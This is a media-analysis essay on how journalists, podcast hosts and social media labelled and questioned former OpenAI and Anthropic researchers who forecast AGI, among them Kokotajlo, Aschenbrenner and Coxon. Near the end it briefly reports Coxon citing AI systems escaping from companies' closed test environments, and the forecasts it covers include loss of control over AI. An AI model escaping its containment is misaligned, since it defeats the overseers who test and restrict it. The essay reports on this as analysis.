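Farhadi objects to the forecast, not to its author. If he is right, how much Kokotajlo had seen at OpenAI would make no difference, but the quotation is too short for a reader to judge. Kokotajlo and colleagues had published research supplements alongside the scenario, so Farhadi can hardly have meant that they offered no evidence at all. He may have meant that extending trends cannot support such specific dates. That is a serious argument, but the column includes neither the argument nor a reply from Kokotajlo and colleagues, so readers can compare only the two men's positions, one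 as the head of an AI lab and the other as a former employee of a different lab.

Roose's own doubts are easier to assess because readers don't need to know anything about his career or Kokotajlo's. He isn't convinced that an AI with superhuman coding ability would automatically gain the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he is wary of forecasts that assume smooth exponential progress without major bottlenecks.

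Roose doesn't say how long Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI or whether he still owned part of it. A reader who stopped after five paragraphs would know about the resignation, the governance team and the internal reports, but not about Farhadi, the 70% figure or effective altruism, which come in the twelfth to fourteenth paragraphs.

### Aschenbrenner, from the essay to the hedge fund

In June 2024 the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph ran a headline that attributed Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI in 2027 to a "former OpenAI researcher". The headline did not mention his fund, which had been public from the start and gave him a stake in the forecast.

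Axios covered the same essay that month and introduced Aschenbrenner in its first sentence as "formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team" and now the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. This took fewer than 20 words, so a news site evidently can fit a fairly full description into a short article. But Axios didn't explain what the Superalignment team did, which most readers in 2024 would not have known. It also didn't mention that OpenAI had fired him.

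The Axios article consists mainly of ten points from the essay, most of them in Aschenbrenner's own words. A short "reality check" follows, which mentions his roots in effective altruism and says that, as an AI investor, he's "not a disinterested party". The only sceptic is Scott Rosenberg, Axios's managing editor, who says that Aschenbrenner's view of AGI is a minority one in the industry and that most experts don't think AGI will inevitably develop out of current models. Axios doesn't name any of these experts. In November 2026, the headline on Croxton's story cited unnamed "experts" for the opposite view.

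By October 2025, the coverage focused on Aschenbrenner's $1.5 billion hedge fund. Goldman's headline in Fortune calls him a "former OpenAI researcher" and then mentions the fund. In the second paragraph, Goldman reports that he spent a "controversial year" at OpenAI and lost his job there. Later in the article, Goldman names his team, explains its task and gives both sides' accounts of the dismissal. This is by far the most complete description of him in these three outlets, though a long magazine profile has more room for detail than a brief news item.

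Goldman spoke to more than a dozen friends, former colleagues, acquaintances, investors and Silicon Valley insiders. Many stayed anonymous because they feared the consequences of speaking about powerful people. Several of the critics are former OpenAI researchers, so the label gives them authority as well. One says Aschenbrenner's "superpower" is knowing how to capture the attention of powerful people, and adds that the timing of the essay was perfect "even if the details were wrong". Goldman describes another as a "former OpenAI governance researcher", a more precise label than many stories have given Kokotajlo. This person says some people who worry about existential risk think Aschenbrenner sold out.

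Most of the criticism of Aschenbrenner concerns his motives, his inexperience as a fund manager and the effect of encouraging a race with China. None of Goldman's sources disputes a particular step in his argument for AGI by 2027, so readers learn fairly little about whether his forecast was sound. Scott Aaronson, the most prominent source she names, admired the essay and worried mainly about who would use it.

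According to the profile, several researchers also told Goldman that at a holiday party Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI) OpenAI had. Two said they overheard it. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny it, and a representative says Aschenbrenner bases his discussions of AI trends on public information. If the story is true, it would be direct evidence that he knew at least one sensitive figure, though not that he used it in the essay.

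Goldman also reports that Graham Duncan, who invested his own money in the fund and advises it, was impressed by Aschenbrenner's "insider perspective" and described him and his research director, Carl Shulman, as insiders. But she describes Shulman as an AI forecaster and governance researcher who once worked at an investment firm, and she mentions no job at an AI company. Duncan seems to have used "insiders" to mean people in the circle that discusses AGI, a looser standard than having worked at OpenAI.

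Some investors trusted Aschenbrenner a good deal. In January 2025, when many investors panicked over a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." By then he had also written his essay and started his fund, so it is hard to tell how much his year at OpenAI contributed to that trust.

### Eight stories compared

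The table compares eight stories about Aschenbrenner's or Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts. They were chosen to include newspapers, a business magazine and trade sites, with both long and short pieces. Because the sample isn't random, the counts don't show how common each practice is in the press as a whole.

The entries for Axios, Roose and Goldman cover the whole text. The Cointelegraph entry covers only the headline, and the others mainly cover the headline and opening lines. A dash means the information doesn't appear in the part covered. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), both trade stories from 7 January 2026, were not discussed earlier.

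| Story | Label used | Team named | Length of service | Manner of leaving | Present financial interest | Independent critic quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cointelegraph, June 2024 (Aschenbrenner) | "former OpenAI researcher" | – | – | – | – | – |
| Axios, June 2024 (Aschenbrenner) | "formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team" | Superalignment | – | – | AI investment firm | No, only its own managing editor |
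| Roose in The Star, April 2025 (Kokotajlo) | "a former OpenAI researcher" | Governance | – | Left over concerns about recklessness | – | Ali Farhadi |
| Goldman, October 2025 (Aschenbrenner) | "former OpenAI researcher" | Superalignment | About a year | Fired, with both accounts | Hedge fund, in the headline | Aaronson and unnamed former colleagues |
| Guardian story in Irish Examiner, January 2026 (Kokotajlo) | "AI expert" in headline, "a former employee of OpenAI" in text | – | – | – | – | A second expert, on other people's timelines |
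| eWeek, 7 January 2026 (Kokotajlo) | "Leading AI Doomsayer" in subheading, "former OpenAI researcher" in text | – | – | – | – | – |
| TechCentral.ie, 7 January 2026 (Kokotajlo) | "AI expert" in headline, "Former OpenAI employee" in text | – | – | – | – | – |
| BTW Media, undated (Kokotajlo) | "Former OpenAI researcher" in headline, "governance researcher" in text | Governance | – | – | – | – |

The second expert in the Guardian story, whom Briefly quotes, says many people had also pushed their timelines back as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. This supports Kokotajlo's revision more than it challenges it.

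The wording varies even among stories about Kokotajlo from the same week. "Former OpenAI employee" is the most cautious phrase because it doesn't specify what he did there. "AI expert" is the boldest because it asserts his expertise without giving a basis for it. "AI doomsayer" describes his opinion instead of his credential. eWeek includes both, describing him as a prominent voice in AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher.

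Only Goldman gives the length of service, though Roose could have done so by adding "for two years." Four of the eight entries mention the team, so editors can evidently find room for it. Both stories that mention a financial interest are about Aschenbrenner, whose fund is easier to explain than Kokotajlo's OpenAI equity.

### Who AI stories quote

Several researchers have counted the sources in AI coverage. The clearest recent figures come from Barakat (2024), *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, which analyses New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of all the people mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in the industry and only 3.5% came from civil society organisations.

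Barakat also found that the newspaper typically relied on industry insiders for statements about what a technology could do, and that some articles called them simply "AI experts". Another article called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". People from universities and nonprofits appeared less often, and usually as sceptics.

A former employee of an AI company doesn't fit neatly into this division. Kokotajlo belonged to civil society in 2025 because he ran a nonprofit, but his label placed him in industry. A reporter who wanted technical credibility and distance from the company could get both from one person, which may be part of the label's appeal. Farhadi, who also ran a nonprofit, appears in Roose's column in the role that Barakat found typical for people outside the industry. Barakat did not count former employees separately, so we can't tell from her figures how often reporters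 chose them as sources.

Industry sources were prominent well before ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* covered eight months of reporting in six British news outlets and found that industry supplied more sources than any other group. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* puts industry's share in that 2018 study at 33% of unique sources, almost twice academia's. The institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* later examined the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States and found that a very small number of them received most of the news mentions. So the press was already returning to a few familiar names before a former OpenAI researcher could expect the public to recognise the company.

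Reporters also sometimes leave out the people who know the work best. In American news articles on AI in radiology, 68% neither quoted nor interviewed a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *AI in radiology receives more positive coverage in U.S. news media*. AGI forecasting has no equivalent profession, so a reporter has no obvious person to call. Having worked for a well-known company may be the easiest qualification to explain to an editor.

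Newer studies deal more with tone than with sources. For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman collected 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and the rest served as a comparison. Piper and Pearman used two language models to extract each article's moral and judge whether its tone was negative, neutral or positive.

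Piper and Pearman found that North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral. Much of that gap came from a general tendency toward negative reporting, and it fell to 5.0 points when the researchers adjusted for tone. North American articles had an estimated 33.1% chance of a negative tone if they were about AI and 40.8% if they were about other subjects.

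This may help explain why American outlets welcomed former employees who gave warnings. Editors who already favour cautionary stories have a use for a researcher who quits a famous company and predicts disaster, whether or not the forecast is sound. The study can't confirm this, because Piper and Pearman did not record whom the articles quoted and their data end before *AI 2027* came out.

Tone also depends on the kind of story. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) analysed 498 articles on how Danish companies used AI and rated 47% of them positive. Reporters on those stories could ask companies how the technology they had already bought was working. AGI had not arrived, so reporters covering it had to rely much more on who was making the prediction.

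João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They dispute the common view that journalists simply hyped AI. According to the University of Manchester's summary of their work, *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies develop and deploy AI. By that standard, quoting a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AGI is not enough, because the researcher may share the companies' belief that AGI is coming soon.

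## How podcast hosts introduced and questioned them

Podcast hosts have much more time than newspaper reporters. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, talked to Kokotajlo for about an hour in May 2025, and Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 interview with Aschenbrenner lasted about four and a half hours. In that time, a host can establish what the guest did at OpenAI and ask how much of the forecast came from their time there.

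A podcast host chooses the guest and introduces them to regular listeners, who know and presumably trust the host. Even a neutral introduction therefore works a little like a personal reference. The guest then speaks at length, usually with no critic present, so a weak answer goes unchallenged unless the host notices it.

### The introductions

In the audio of Douthat (2025), *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat describes Kokotajlo as a researcher at OpenAI "who quit because he thought the company was acting recklessly". Douthat says he is sceptical that the danger is so immediate, but that "it's important to hear from insiders" who take it seriously. He is vouching for Kokotajlo as an insider rather than for the forecast. He doesn't mention that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI 13 months earlier, nor does he mention the governance team.

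The Times also published an edited transcript with a different introduction, in which Douthat calls his guest "an A.I. researcher" and leaves out OpenAI, the resignation, the word "insiders" and his own doubts. Readers first learn that Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI about halfway through, when Douthat brings it up in a question and discloses that the Times is in litigation with the company over copyright. The label "A.I. researcher" doesn't rely on OpenAI's prestige, but it describes Kokotajlo's current work and could easily suggest that he builds AI. When Douthat asks whether AI could be conscious, Kokotajlo replies that this is a question for philosophers rather than AI researchers, and that he happens to have trained as a philosopher.

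Patel gave the warmest and most informative introduction. He called Aschenbrenner "my friend", named the Superalignment team, and said Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm with money from well-known technology investors. He added that, of the three people who had taught him most about AI, Aschenbrenner was probably the most significant. The interview came out on the same day as *Situational Awareness*, so many people would have first heard of the essay through this endorsement. Within about a minute, they also heard about the friendship, the fund and the job in safety research, all of which might make them more cautious.

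Journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton interviewed Kokotajlo on their technology podcast, Hard Fork, a week after *AI 2027* appeared. In the episode, The New York Times' *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), Roose introduces him as a former OpenAI employee who became "something of a whistleblower". Roose's column of the same month was more specific, naming the governance team. Newton bases Kokotajlo's credibility on his forecasts, which listeners can check more easily than his work at OpenAI. He says Kokotajlo has "a lot of credibility" because he tried in 2021 to predict roughly the present and got many things right.

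Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, said he had worked at OpenAI but not what he did there. She spent more of her introduction on how he left. In the transcript on the podcast's feed, she says that refusing the non-disparagement agreement "meant giving up millions of dollars in equity". The transcript on the website reads "risking giving up", which is correct, since Kokotajlo kept the equity. The difference matters because the sacrifice is the only evidence of his independence in the introduction.

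Hosts still used the label after Kokotajlo had published more forecasts and proposals. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who hosts Lawfare's podcast Scaling Laws, introduced him as a "former OpenAI researcher" in an episode about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal from his group. The summary of a second 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) instead identifies him by his two publications.

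### Asking an insider what the leaders believe

About half an hour into the interview, Douthat asks Kokotajlo whether the people pushing hardest towards AGI hope for the best case or see themselves in a power game that ends with one of them as world dictator. A former employee should be especially useful on this question, because outsiders have to rely mostly on what these leaders choose to say in public.

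When Kokotajlo hesitates, Douthat tells him to be honest. Kokotajlo begins a sentence with "I can't" and breaks off, and Douthat assures him that they aren't discussing any single individual. Kokotajlo may have been worried about confidentiality, or he may only have meant that he couldn't read other people's minds, but Douthat doesn't ask which.

Kokotajlo then warns that it is hard to know what the leaders really think, because one shouldn't take their words at face value. He says, however, that people at the highest level of these companies have discussed such things internally for years. His example is a set of emails released in court cases involving OpenAI, though the claim sounds like inside information. In the emails, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk argued over who would control the company, which they claimed to have founded to prevent an AGI dictatorship under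 Demis Hassabis, the leader of the rival lab DeepMind. Anyone could read the emails by May 2025, and they dated from years before Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022.

He also says there have been many internal discussions about losing control of AI. This may well come from his own experience, but he doesn't say who took part, when, or what they concluded. He could have been keeping a confidence, so the lack of detail doesn't show that he saw nothing. But without those details, the answer gave listeners little that they couldn't have learned from someone who had followed the court cases.

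The next exchange is weaker evidence. Douthat asks whether the leaders expect something to supersede the human race, and Kokotajlo answers that they "definitely" do, although he has just said that he doesn't know what they really think. He adds that an extremely common idea is that AI will run everything while people enjoy the wealth it creates. Douthat says he gets the sense that some people in AI consider it "speciesist" to care too much about human survival. Kokotajlo agrees that some do, and Douthat replies, "That's good to know."

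Douthat supplied the idea himself, and Kokotajlo only agreed with it. The exchange makes a columnist's impression of Silicon Valley sound like testimony from a former insider. Douthat doesn't ask whether Kokotajlo heard the idea at OpenAI, how many people held it, or whether any of them were in charge.

### Questions about the job

Patel asked much more about Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI. One chapter of the interview, almost 15 minutes long, is about how it ended. Patel asked why the Superalignment team had broken up, whether a report that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking was accurate, and whether he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Patel called Aschenbrenner's account of the leak "pretty thin" as a reason and asked whether there was anything else.

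The interview drew out some facts that don't flatter Aschenbrenner. He said OpenAI had also accused him of being unforthcoming because he didn't at first remember whom he had sent the disputed document to. He explained that it was more than six months old and had taken him a day to write. He admitted that he had probably been annoying about security and not always diplomatic. He also claimed that he had since spoken to a few dozen former colleagues and that all of them thought the firing was "insane". Listeners had no way to check this, and nobody from OpenAI was there to answer. Patel briefly offered a defence of the company, suggesting that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, and then largely rebutted it himself.

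Nearly all of these questions concern Aschenbrenner's departure, so they help listeners judge his independence and candour, but listeners learn much less about what he knew. When Aschenbrenner said earlier in the interview that AGI had become real to him in 2023, Patel asked who else felt the same way rather than what Aschenbrenner had seen at OpenAI that year.

Aschenbrenner later gave a reason to trust insiders less. He said people "in the trenches" see the trend lines less clearly. They are struggling to make the next model work, so they may underrate the field's progress over several years. If he is right, a year at OpenAI could have made his forecast worse, and his advantage came from stepping back to look at graphs that outsiders also had. He was answering a question about national security, and Patel didn't pursue the remark.

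In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez didn't ask what Kokotajlo had worked on or could see at OpenAI. Her main question about the company was how it had felt to give away his equity when he had children. He answered that OpenAI paid so well that his family would have been fine either way, that he had been "very tempted" to sign, and that he had kept the equity in the end. His sacrifice was therefore smaller than her question implied. She asked it near the end of the interview, so anyone who stopped listening before then could have believed he had lost millions. She closed by thanking him for "making big sacrifices".

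Kokotajlo said the most about his access, and he did so without being asked. He was discussing the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long the tasks take a person. He conjectured that this length roughly matches the length of the tasks companies train the systems on. If so, keeping up the trend will require much more expensive training, and progress could slow when companies run short of money. Someone at a leading lab could presumably check this in an afternoon. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI 17 months earlier, said he couldn't verify it "because I don't work at these companies anymore", though it concerned one of the main numbers behind his timeline.

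Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez that he had come to distrust some of what insiders told him. He said people at Anthropic and OpenAI often swore by their AI coding assistants, and a few thought the tools had doubled the overall pace of progress. METR then ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools while believing they were working faster. Kokotajlo pointed out that the conditions were hard for the AI, since the programmers knew their large codebases well and mostly had little practice with the tools. He still concluded that the most enthusiastic insiders were probably biased, and this was one reason his median had moved back to 2029. A listener could reasonably follow his example and give published experiments more weight than the impressions of a forecaster who used to work at a lab.

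Rodriguez did test one claim based on access. Kokotajlo said that security staff at AI companies had told him the Chinese government had probably penetrated their systems already. She asked whether this was a common view. He replied that his group hadn't surveyed everybody at the companies, and that he was reporting the views of the experts they had talked to. The claim therefore rested on an unknown number of current contacts rather than on his old job.

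### Objections without the objectors

Hard Fork did the most to raise critics' objections. Roose had asked several people about *AI 2027* and put their objections to Kokotajlo. A prominent AI researcher, whom Roose didn't name, had thought the scenario was an April Fool's joke. Kokotajlo replied that such people should write their own scenario, and that it would seem outlandish unless it assumed that progress would stall.

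David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made a more specific objection by email. He argued that language models are an extremely powerful version of one part of human thinking, and that strengthening this part doesn't supply the missing ones. He wrote that swimming faster and faster doesn't allow you to fly. Kokotajlo said he agreed. He explained that the superhuman coder in the scenario isn't yet AGI, and that AI companies need several more breakthroughs to reach it. In the scenario, the companies make those breakthroughs within a year because AI is doing much of the research. He added that this stage could easily take five times as long, or a fifth of the time.

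If Autor had been in the studio, he could have raised the central point of disagreement by asking why a system that lacks those parts of human thinking would be good at discovering how to supply them. Roose moved on to an objection from Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who thought that describing a disaster so vividly might help bring it about. Kokotajlo said he shared this worry, and was gambling that telling the public would do more good than harm.

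The hosts didn't ask what Kokotajlo had done at OpenAI, and he didn't use his time there to support the forecast. He did make what he called an "appeal to authority" when one host asked what he would say to people who simply expect AI progress to stall. Kokotajlo suggested that they read the literature. For anyone who was only going to defer to others, he said, extremely credible people both inside and outside the companies took all this seriously. He named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had read an early draft and called the scenario plausible. Bengio is an academic, so this argument didn't depend on a job at OpenAI either.

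Other hosts had to raise objections themselves. Douthat drew on his experience writing about American politics to argue that zoning and supply chains would delay robot factories by five to ten years even if AI had perfect designs. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected governments to cut the red tape for fear of losing to China. Douthat probably knew at least as much about this subject as Kokotajlo, whose work at OpenAI was not relevant to it.

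Patel had more technical knowledge and pressed harder on the timeline. Aschenbrenner expected AI to learn to reason through long problems fairly soon, and Patel asked why this should be easy when evolution had taken so long to produce it. Aschenbrenner replied that training on text had already given models a great deal of knowledge, much as school gives a student enough to start studying alone. He guessed that models would learn this kind of reasoning in six months to three years. He supported the argument with published papers, and Patel didn't ask whether anything he had seen at OpenAI made him more confident.

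Patel was also not an independent examiner. He told listeners that he, Aschenbrenner and a few others met for dinner before his interviews to work out what to ask, and that one of Aschenbrenner's points might sound familiar because Patel had already used it in a question to another guest. Patel may have shared some of Aschenbrenner's blind spots, having learned so much of the subject from him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that the central discussion was about the consequences of AGI rather than whether it would come soon. The first 20 minutes of the four-and-a-half-hour interview do cover timing.

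### Caveats that the promotion left out

When Douthat turned to the forecast in the first few minutes, Kokotajlo said that the scenario was only one possibility and that he was now guessing "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat joked that this meant an extra year of human civilisation.

People who saw only the episode's title and description, or the transcript's headline, would not have learned that Kokotajlo's guess had moved to 2028. The title doesn't mention a date. The description gives the scenario's name, "AI 2027", and mentions that Kokotajlo "was once a researcher for OpenAI". The Times headlined the transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In the audio, Douthat opens by saying that the forecast could come true within a few short years. In the transcript's opening, he says "by 2027", and Kokotajlo revises that date moments later. The headline gave people who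 never opened the article a date that Kokotajlo no longer thought most likely, though an editor could defend using it because the year is in the scenario's name and the transcript includes the correction.

80,000 Hours did better on the date, prominently giving Kokotajlo's 2029 median in its summary of the September interview, also by Rodriguez. The summary also says that he puts a 10–20% probability on a long plateau. But it wrongly gives his median when AI 2027 was published as 2027. Rodriguez correctly says in the interview that it had already moved to 2028.

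The summary is less careful about what Kokotajlo had heard from insiders. Near the top, it gives the quotation about Chinese penetration of the labs and calls this "the working assumption" of the people who protect the labs' models. It omits his admission that nobody had surveyed those people.

### Which interviews tested the credential

| Interview | How the host introduced the guest | Questions about role or access | What the guest answered |
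|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2024 | Friend, Superalignment team, launching an investment firm | Why he joined, why OpenAI fired him, what he refused to sign | A full account of the dismissal, and little about unpublished results |
| The New York Times (Hard Fork), April 2025 | Former OpenAI employee, "something of a whistleblower" | None | – |
| Douthat, May 2025 | OpenAI researcher who quit over recklessness | What AI leaders believe | General claims about internal discussions, with public emails as the example |
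| Rodriguez, September 2025 | Worked at OpenAI, gave up equity to speak freely | How it felt to give up the equity | He had kept it |

Of the four interviews, only Patel's tested the credential at any length, and it mostly tested whether Aschenbrenner was free to criticise OpenAI. A listener could form a reasonable view of that, but not of whether he knew anything that made AGI by 2027 more likely. Douthat used the credential to justify the invitation, then tested it, perhaps without meaning to, by asking a question that an insider should have been able to answer better than others. Rodriguez used it as a sign of courage, and Kokotajlo himself corrected the record. Hard Fork used it least. Roose and Newton relied on the 2021 forecast and tested the new one against its critics, which was more useful for deciding whether to believe the new forecast.

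Hosts could have asked each guest whether he would have given the same date if he had never worked at OpenAI. Either man could have answered without revealing anything confidential. Hosts can't be expected to get a company's secrets from a guest, who may be legally unable to describe what he saw.

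## How the label spread on social media, and the Jacob Coxon case

Podcast listeners can hear a forecaster talk for an hour or more, but people scrolling through X or a news aggregator often see only a headline and may repost it without opening the story. Writers who rework another outlet's story can also change how it describes the forecaster or the forecast.

### From "governance researcher" to "OpenAI insider"

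When the *Right to Warn* letter appeared in June 2024, Kokotajlo told The New York Times that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The New York Post (2024) repeated the estimate the next day, calling him a "former OpenAI employee" who had joined in 2022 to chart AI's progress and left in April. It also reported that he gave researchers a 50% chance of achieving AGI.

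Futurism then called Kokotajlo an "OpenAI Insider" in its headline, and its article reported the 50% chance as a conviction that the industry would achieve AGI by 2027. The aggregator Best of AI repeated Futurism's headline in its listing, *OpenAI Insider Estimates 70 Percent Chance That AI Will Destroy* (2024), above a summary that begins "Former OpenAI governance researcher". Windows Central, citing Futurism, introduced its passage about Kokotajlo with the words "OpenAI insider says AI will lead to inevitable doom".

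*Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction*, an undated article by Smith, gives the same percentage. The site marks the article as AI-generated and cites a social media post about a recent interview. Kokotajlo may have said something new in that interview, but he had already given the Times the 70% figure for a wider range of outcomes.

| Outlet | Most prominent description | Fuller description in the text | The 70% refers to |
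|---|---|---|---|
| New York Post | "former OpenAI employee" | Joined in 2022 to chart AI's progress, left in April | AI destroying or severely harming humanity |
| Best of AI, repeating Futurism's headline | "OpenAI Insider" | "Former OpenAI governance researcher" | AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity |
| Windows Central | "OpenAI insider" | "former OpenAI governance researcher" | AI ending humanity |
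| Smith | "Ex-OpenAI Researcher" | "Former OpenAI governance researcher" | Human extinction by 2029 |

The last three stories used the word "governance" in their text but not in their headlines, so only people who opened them could learn roughly what Kokotajlo had done. "Insider" is also less accurate than "former employee", because it suggests he could still see what was happening at OpenAI, which he had left two months earlier.

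As the description became less specific, the claim became stronger. A catastrophe could leave most people alive, and a 70% chance of doom is not "inevitable doom". Smith's version is the most extreme, but its page showed only 48 views.

When Kokotajlo and Lifland posted the scenario *AI 2027* on a forum, they copied the author notes from its website and kept the words "former OpenAI researcher". The notes also linked to Kokotajlo's place on TIME's list of influential people in AI and to the Times column about him, so press coverage had become one of his credentials. In *OpenAI Insider's 2027 AGI Timeline Leaks*, the website Stork.AI called the scenario a "memo" and compared it to a leaked strategy document, although Kokotajlo had published it on a public website a year after leaving OpenAI.

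### The 80,000 Hours video

Many people first encountered *AI 2027* through *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video of about 35 minutes that retells the scenario. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released it in July 2025. The organisation wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for "the broader public to enter the conversation".

The presenter, Aric Floyd, calls the scenario the work of "a thoroughly impressive group of researchers" led by Kokotajlo. Floyd lists several correct predictions that Kokotajlo made in 2021 and says Kokotajlo is known for being "very early and very right", but leaves out the predictions that were wrong. He also never mentions that Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, although the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which also played the narration, does. Floyd does introduce Helen Toner as a former OpenAI board member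 before quoting her view that superintelligence is not science fiction.

The video therefore gives Kokotajlo authority mostly through his forecasting record, though viewers heard a flattering version of it.

80,000 Hours had expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, and it later passed 10 million views. On average, people watched 29% of it, or about ten minutes. Floyd praises the authors in the opening minutes, but the experts who disagree with them appear only after both of the scenario's endings, a point many viewers probably never reached.

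80,000 Hours lists "credibility signals" (citing serious researchers) among 14 likely reasons for the video's success. The others include the story, the presenter and the high production quality. 80,000 Hours also concedes it has no good data on who watches the video or whether it changes what they do. The view count shows how widely the forecast spread, but not whether people believed it.

### Coxon's resignation

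On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview shortly before 8 p.m. in New York, and Coxon posted a seven-message thread on X less than 20 minutes later.

In the first message, he wrote that he had spent three years doing pretraining research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving AI systems would do the research needed to build better ones, which could make progress too fast for people to control. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban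 on making models more capable.

Coxon spent most of those three years at OpenAI. In an interview the next day, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his shares would have begun to vest, so he must have started in about May 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, citing Business Insider, reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects, including GPT-4o. If he worked for three years without a long break, he spent about two years and eight months at OpenAI.

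In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) accepts the four months but also cites a report that Coxon joined Anthropic in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Coxon's own figure is more credible because it fits what he told Axios about his shares.

"Former OpenAI researcher" would have described most of Coxon's career in AI, but reporters usually put Anthropic first because he had just left that company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, calls him "an Anthropic engineer" in the opening sentence. So does Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which criticises the warning. Others named both employers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes him as "an Anthropic researcher who previously worked at OpenAI", and Gonzales (2026), in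 *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, gives the same history.

Fortune made the clearest mistake, in its headline for an Associated Press story. The text of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon said he had spent three years doing research at both companies. The headline refers to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", meaning Anthropic, which overstates his time there by a factor of nine. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) carried the same story without the error.

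Descriptions of him were even shorter on X. One Fox News programme called him a "former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher", while Anderson Cooper's programme on CNN called him a "former Anthropic employee". Pramila Jayapal, a member of the US Congress, didn't name him and wrote that "researchers for AI companies" were warning about systems that could "kill us all", so readers of her post couldn't tell that one person had been reporting what his colleagues believed.

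### More than 100 million views

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) compared the reach of Coxon's post with that of two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

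| Resignation | Views on X |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | more than 100 million |

According to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, but the figures are for views, and X can count the same person more than once.

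Coxon reached many more people than Leike, even though Leike had led research on controlling advanced AI and Coxon was little known, with almost no earlier activity on his account. Seniority therefore doesn't explain the difference, and neither does having worked at a leading AI company, since both had. That credential may still have been necessary, because the same warning from someone outside the industry would probably have attracted little notice.

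Lichtenberg mainly credits timing. By September 2026 a large majority of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and politicians from both parties had begun to restrict construction. Coxon also credited timing when WIRED asked him, but he pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping from companies' closed test environments. paddo gives more weight to the Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

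Lichtenberg also describes a less flattering mechanism, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People who keep encountering a belief recall it more easily, so it seems more plausible to them, and some of them repeat it to others. The belief can spread this way without anyone adding evidence. If a thousand people repost Coxon's thread after reading only the thread, a reader sees a thousand apparent endorsements of one person's testimony.

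Information cascades work in a similar way. Once enough people have visibly endorsed a claim, it can be reasonable for the next person to trust the crowd over their own judgement. But others learn nothing new from that person's endorsement, because it only copies the earlier ones.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. As Lichtenberg points out, Coxon's reach is therefore not evidence that he is more credible than Sharma. It doesn't count against him either. To decide whether to believe Coxon, a reader can look for people who had separate grounds for agreeing or disagreeing with him.

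### Was he too junior, or too new?

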